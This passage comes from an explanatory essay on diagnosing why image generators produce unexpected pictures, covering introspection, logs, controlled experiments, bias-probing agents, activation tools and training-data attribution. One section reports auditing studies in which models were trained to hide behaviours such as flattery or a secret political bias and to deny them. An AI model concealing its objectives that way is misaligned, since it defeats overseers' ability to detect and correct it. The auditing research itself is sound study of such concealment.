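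With text, an outside model can judge another model's behaviour about as well as that model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to judge claims about their own behaviour and compared them with Opus 4.8, which had no such training and read only the transcript. The trained models' AUROC scores were within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. This shows that an outsider with good general knowledge can make up for lacking inside access, but not that such access is worthless, because Opus 4.8 is a more capable model. No one has tested whether a chatbot knows enough about image generators to do the same for pictures.

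If the chat model itself added green grass to the prompt, its account of why could in principle be introspection. But writing a prompt is a text task, so the experiments above suggest that the chat model would explain the added grass at most slightly better than another language model that could read the same conversation.

### When one network writes and draws

If one network generates both text and images, it could in principle introspect on how it made a picture. A later explanation is introspective only if some information from generating the picture is still available when the user asks, the explanation depends on that information, and it is more reliable than the account of an outsider who sees the same prompt and picture.

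Information can survive in this way in a typical language model, because the activations for earlier tokens remain available while the model writes later ones. If the program discards them, it can recompute practically the same activations from the same text. Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models can use these earlier activations. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked Claude about it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text.

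In both cases, Lindsey had inserted the word, so Claude had not chosen it. When Claude claimed the word as its own, its report depended on a real internal state but was wrong about why the word was there. An introspective report can therefore be a false diagnosis. Diagnosis also doesn't require introspection, since a doctor can correctly diagnose a patient without it.

For pictures, what survives depends on how the system is built:

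| How the system makes and keeps the picture | What is left from the drawing process when the user asks why |
|---|---|
| The network draws with visual tokens, which stay in the conversation | The activations for those tokens, stored or recomputed |
| The network draws with visual tokens, but the program keeps only the finished image file | Nothing internal, because the network has to look at the file as any viewer would |
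| The network removes noise step by step | Nothing internal, unless the program saves activations from the steps |
| The network writes visual tokens, and a diffusion stage turns them into the picture | Activations for the tokens if they stay in the conversation, but nothing from the diffusion stage |

OpenAI's description of image generation as embedded in GPT-4o's architecture doesn't specify which of these applies. Drafts and written reasoning may also remain in the conversation, but anyone who can see them can use them equally well, so reading them isn't introspection. The network also couldn't easily introspect on the seed, because the surrounding program sets the temperature and makes the random choices, and the network receives only the results of those choices.

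All the experiments on introspection described above used text, so they leave open whether a network can report on how it drew a picture. Researchers could test this by asking the same network about the same picture twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new one containing the picture, the prompts, and any rewritten prompt, draft or written reasoning from the original. Without all this material in the new conversation, the first answer might be better only because the network had more to read. With it, only the first answer could use anything else left over from the drawing process. If the first answers were no more accurate over many pictures with known causes, there would be no sign of privileged access.

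## What experiments, logs and internal access add

An explainer given only the request and the picture often can't distinguish a hidden rewrite of the request from an unlucky random seed. It has a better chance with access to the generator's records, or if it can rerun the generator or examine its internals. Records take the least work to use because they only have to be read.

### What a log settles

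| Record | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | Did the generator receive words the user never wrote? | Would the picture have looked different without them? |
| Model version | Which generator made the picture? | Would another version have drawn it differently? |
| Seed | Which random starting point did the picture have? | Do most other seeds give the same result? |
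| Filter decisions | Did a filter refuse the request or force a second run? | What would the picture have looked like without the filter? |

The questions in the last column are counterfactual, and a log covers only the run that took place, so it is better for ruling causes out than for confirming them. If the rewritten prompt is identical to the user's, the rewriting step didn't add the meadow. If it contains "lush, green grass", the added words are a likely cause but not a confirmed one, since the generator might have drawn grass without them.

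Knowing the seed makes experiments much easier, though the seed alone doesn't explain the picture. With the same seed, prompt, settings and model version, the program can usually reproduce the picture, so an experimenter can change one word of the prompt and see its effect. Without the seed, differences in the new picture could come from either the changed word or a different seed.

The rewritten prompt in the log shows that the rewriter added the meadow, but not why. OpenAI published an instruction it had used to make GPT-4 expand prompts, but Sheng and colleagues point out that the full guidelines, including any on how to depict animals, are not public.

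Gaps in a log are ambiguous. An empty filter field could mean that no filter acted, or that the product doesn't record filter decisions. A chatbot's summary of a log is still text the chatbot generated, so the user should ask for the recorded prompt itself.

### Testing a diagnosis by experiment

An explainer that can run the generator can test its own guess. For a picture, the procedure could go like this:

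1. Turn the puzzle into a yes-or-no question, such as "Are the cows outdoors?", and don't change it later.
2. List the rival causes, including chance.
3. For each cause, find a change that removes it and leaves everything else alone.
4. Generate new pictures from the original request and from each changed version, every one in a separate conversation. Leave out the picture that raised the question, because someone chose it for looking odd.
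5. Answer the question for each picture without knowing which version produced it.
6. Compare the shares of "yes".
7. If no single change matters, remove two suspected causes together, in case one was a backup for the other.

Sheng and colleagues' figures allow a small test of this kind, on a chatbot's possible explanation that the cows are on pasture because the word "typical" calls up an idealised scene. With rewriting on, DALL-E 3 drew pasture every time, with or without that word. With rewriting stopped, 56 per cent of the pictures showed indoor scenes when the prompt included the word, and 60 per cent did when it didn't. With 100 pictures of each, that gap is well within sampling error. There is therefore no sign that the explanation, though reasonable, is true for this generator.

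The experimenter also has to check that each change worked as intended. The instruction against rewriting failed with the longest farm request. Without the logged prompts, someone could easily have concluded from the small drop in outdoor pictures that rewriting hardly mattered for that request.

### How many images it takes

Write *p*₁ for the true share of outdoor pictures with the original request, *p*₂ for the share after the change, and *n* for the number of pictures per version. The usual standard is a 5 per cent significance level, meaning a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The number of pictures is then roughly

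*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power: it is (1.96 + 0.84)², with a little rounding. To tell 50 per cent from 35 per cent, the experimenter needs

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 = 167

or about 170 pictures per version. The formula breaks down for very large effects, where a few pictures are enough, but an exact calculation is easy. With five pictures per version, a fall from 94 to 4 per cent would give a statistically significant result 91 per cent of the time. The commonest outcome would be five outdoor pictures before the change and none after it.

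| Share before and after the change | Pictures per version |
|---|---|
| 94% and 4% | 5 |
| 50% and 20% | About 40 |
| 50% and 35% | About 170 |
| 50% and 45% | About 1,560 |

A user can therefore find out in a few minutes whether a hidden rewrite moved the cows outdoors, but probably can't find out whether one adjective slightly raised the odds. If a chatbot tests two pictures and reports a result, that result is almost no evidence about an effect that small.

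Testing several causes raises the chance of a false alarm. If an explainer runs independent tests on four causes that don't matter, each at the 5 per cent level, it will report at least one of them about 19 per cent of the time. A simple correction is to test each at 1.25 per cent, which raises the number of pictures needed from 170 to about 240. The explainer should also set that number in advance, because if it keeps generating pictures until the result looks convincing, it will eventually find an effect that isn't there.

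Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation by CHIVE, the automated system that ran such experiments on text models, at about $1.90. A cheaper version, with 10 answers per test instead of 30, fewer experiments and one check of the conclusion instead of five, cost about $0.90. These prices cover the model that plans and judges the experiments but not the cost of running the target, which could easily be larger for pictures. At an assumed 4 cents a picture, making 170 pictures in each of two versions would cost nearly $14, while making five in each would cost 40 cents.

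A cheap investigator may be good enough. Karvonen and colleagues found that an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price of Claude Opus. The measured effect of an edit comes from rerunning the target, so it doesn't depend much on the investigator's ability, though the written explanation does. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, and they use only the measured effects as correct answers.

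### Agents that experiment on image generators

Several systems already vary prompts and compare the resulting pictures, mostly to find biases. In *TIBET* (2023), GPT-3 lists the ways in which pictures of a prompt might be biased and writes changed prompts for each one. The image generator makes a set of pictures for every prompt, and the system compares the sets. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) uses a similar method to look for side effects. It changes the prompt along one dimension, such as gender, and checks every picture against the same questions. For a picture of a farm, this would mean checking whether adding "in a barn" also changed the breed of cow.

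Other systems search for prompts that expose a bias. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) tested image generators that researchers had already corrected for bias. The generators seemed balanced on hand-written prompts, but the search found natural-sounding prompts for which up to 76 per cent of the people pictured were male. A few obvious test prompts can therefore miss a bias that depends on context.

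In *MineTheGap*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) evolve prompts with a genetic algorithm. A language model writes a batch, the system keeps the prompts that give the least varied pictures, and the language model modifies them for the next round. Three generators asked for "a photo of a nurse" mostly drew women. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also made most of its pictures grey, and FLUX often added a mask. The search finds such patterns but doesn't explain them. In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested one possible cause of bias, guidance strength, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. For 45 prompts, they generated 15 pictures at each of several strengths, reusing the same seeds. Stronger guidance gave more biased sets in all three Stable Diffusion models they tried. Because the prompts and seeds stayed the same, guidance strength is the likely cause of the increase.

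*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest request that an image generator gets wrong. It starts with single things, such as a dog, and adds one attribute at a time. For every request, it generates 25 pictures, and a vision-language model judges whether each one shows what it should. If "dog" fails, the system skips "jumping dog". This can help explain why a complicated picture went wrong, since the generator may be failing on one part of the request. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of 758 things with no attribute attached.

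FailureAtlas sets its cut-off at a success rate of 80 per cent, but 25 pictures give only a rough estimate of that rate. If each picture counts once, something the generator draws correctly 85 per cent of the time would still fail the test about one time in six. FailureAtlas reports hundreds of thousands of failures, so a fair number of the borderline ones are probably noise.

Newer agents use the result of each test to choose the next. The one in *Open Evaluation Agent* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a question about a generator in ordinary language, writes prompts and examines the results. It needs about 400 samples, compared with 18,000 for a standard image benchmark. Its reliability was uneven when the team compared its verdicts with those of a full video benchmark. In ten trials, it always placed one model's subject consistency in the right range but never did so for another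 model's background consistency. The agent in *APT* (2026) writes test prompts, each with its own marking scheme, to find a generator's weaknesses before further training.

These systems have most of the parts a diagnosing chatbot would need, but they are used to study a generator's general tendencies. They don't start from one user's odd picture and test whether a hidden prompt rewrite, a bias or an unlucky seed produced it. Systems that start from one picture usually aim to repair it, and much of their success often has a simpler explanation. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) replaced elaborate planning with plain repetition, in which the best available generator draws pictures until a checker accepts one. Depending on the checker, this recovered 63 to 90 per cent of the improvement that one such system, GEMS, had achieved.

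### Reading a model's activations

Someone who can read a network's activations might hope to find the cause of an output without any experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on the CHIVE claims about the effects of prompt edits. The predictor could make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- A *sparse autoencoder* splits the activations at a token into a few features, each with a short label.
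- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of the activations at a token.
- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The table gives the AUROC scores for claims about Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
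|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. More tool calls didn't change this, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting the prompts and settings.

The tools mostly reported the right topics but not the connection between them. If parameter names caused a coding error, for example, the output would typically mention the names and the error, but not that one led to the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for 3 of the 479 true claims, meaning those where the edit did change the behaviour. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of the true claims but also for 30 per cent of the false ones, and they added almost nothing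 to what the predictor could get from the transcript.

Sometimes a tool led the predictor away from the right answer. In one case Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. xQc is also a well-known streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder described famous streamers. After reading this description, the predictor lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter from 56 to 32 per cent, although changing it did remove the behaviour.

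Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the poor results. Activations may not contain enough information to establish a cause, in which case a researcher would need the weights or the circuits that connect one activation to the next. Or the information may be there, but current tools may fail to extract it. The tools in their test could also only read activations, so the results are not evidence against methods that change them. Changing the activations would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast.

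### Audits of hidden behaviours

Internal tools have a better record in *auditing games*, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to discover it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams with auditing tools found the objective the model had been trained to conceal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more varied test. Its 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B cover 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and were trained not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version, with or without an extra tool, and named ten possible behaviours. A run succeeded if one of the ten was right.

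The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the targets. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference with targets that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered the rate by about 4 points with the targets most strongly trained against confessing. The best tool, which needed no internal access, used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. It reached 58.0 per cent across all targets, compared with 35.5 per cent for ordinary questioning.

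Karvonen and colleagues describe the benefit of internal tools in such audits as clear, though AuditBench supports that only for some targets. CHIVE found no benefit. Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that narrow training leaves something in the activations that doesn't belong there. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word may show up in its activations during an unrelated conversation, and an auditor can look for it. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt. The auditor would expect to find the prompt's words in the activations, and finding them doesn't show which ones influenced the output.

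The two tests also involved different tasks. AuditBench's auditors had to work out what was odd about the model, while CHIVE's predictors only had to judge a cause they were given. Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right hypothesis was the hard part of auditing. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features about government and regulation, which led the auditor to question the model on AI policy. The auditor found the hidden bias in 8 of 16 runs with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

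A user with a strange picture is closer to the second position, because the strangeness is visible and the likely causes are few. If the text results carry over to images, which nobody seems to have tested, reading activations would help that user less than the auditing games suggest. The same difference matters for the planted-cause test, because a generator fine-tuned to draw pasture may carry traces of the extra training. An internal tool could therefore do well on that planted bias and still fail on a natural one.

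### Attention maps and interventions in image generators

Many image generators connect words to parts of the picture through *cross-attention*. At each step, the network computes how much each region of the unfinished picture draws on each encoded word. For region *i* and word *j*, the weight is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *q*ᵢ is a list of *d* numbers computed from the region, *k*ⱼ is a list of the same length computed from the word, and the sum runs over all the words. The weights for one word, laid out over the picture, form its *attention map*. If the map for "red" is bright over the barn and dark over the tractor, the colour probably went to the wrong object inside the generator and not in an earlier rewrite.

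The map shows where the network used a word, but not what difference the word made. A region can draw heavily on "typical" and still look the same without it. The text encoder also mixes information between words, so the numbers for "barn" may include information from "red". Researchers have debated this issue in language models since 2019, when critics disputed whether attention was enough to explain what a model does, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues.

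An intervention gives firmer evidence, because the experimenter changes something inside the network and observes the effect on the picture. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) used an existing technique called Prompt-to-Prompt to make sets of pictures meant to differ only in the race and gender of the person shown. Changing "Hispanic female doctor" to "Asian male doctor" in the prompt could otherwise alter the background as well. Prompt-to-Prompt copies attention maps from one run into another while the generator removes the noise, so the new picture keeps much of the old one's layout and most of what changes is due to the changed words. The project produced over five million pictures this way.

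Copying the attention maps carries the layout over, so the maps contain much of the layout information. But with the maps held fixed, the experiment shows only what a word does to a picture whose layout can't change, which is narrower than the user's question. If "typical" normally puts the cows outdoors by changing the layout, copying the maps would hide the effect the user asked about. The result also depends on how much the experimenter copies, since larger changes to the picture need fewer shared maps. Outsiders can do this only with a generator whose weights they have, which excludes the commercial products that most people use.

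### Tracing a picture to its training images

*Training-data attribution* looks for the training images that most influenced a generated picture. By the definition of a cause used so far, an image influenced the picture if removing it from the training data would have changed the result. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures this influence in diffusion models. Its method adds noise to the finished picture and compares how the original model and a version without the training image would remove that noise. A larger average difference means the image had more influence.

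Directly computing how much each training image influenced an output is slow. Gradient-based methods, which measure how each image would change the model's weights, can take nearly as much computation as training the model. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this computation in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* by running a slow method in advance and training a search system to imitate it. Their system finds highly influential images in a few seconds, including for Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION, a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web.

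It is harder to check whether these are the right images. The direct test is to remove them and train the generator again, which *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) calls infeasible at the scale of current models. Researchers can run a smaller test by fine-tuning a model on a few chosen images, so that they know which ones are responsible for an output. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) includes a picture made from the prompt "A watercolor illustration of Eevee, in a bamboo forest", with known training images responsible for the watercolour style, for Eevee (a Pokémon character) and for the forest. Its method attributes the three separately. Good results on such tests are encouraging, but the influence of a few fine-tuning images is presumably easier to detect than that of one photograph among billions.

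This kind of search works poorly for stereotypes. If a generator learned from thousands of photographs that farms have meadows, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each gets a tiny influence score even though together they are the cause. FailureAtlas works with groups of images instead, counting how often a failed combination appears in the training captions. It attributes the failure to scarce data when the count is unusually low. This is only a correlation, and Chen and colleagues warn that adding examples might not fully fix the failure.

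Attribution also starts from the prompt that the generator received. For DALL-E 3's farm pictures, a perfect attribution method would have returned photographs of cows on grass, because the rewritten prompt specified grass. Those photographs would correctly show how the generator learned what a pasture looks like, but the user would still not know that another model had added the pasture to the prompt.
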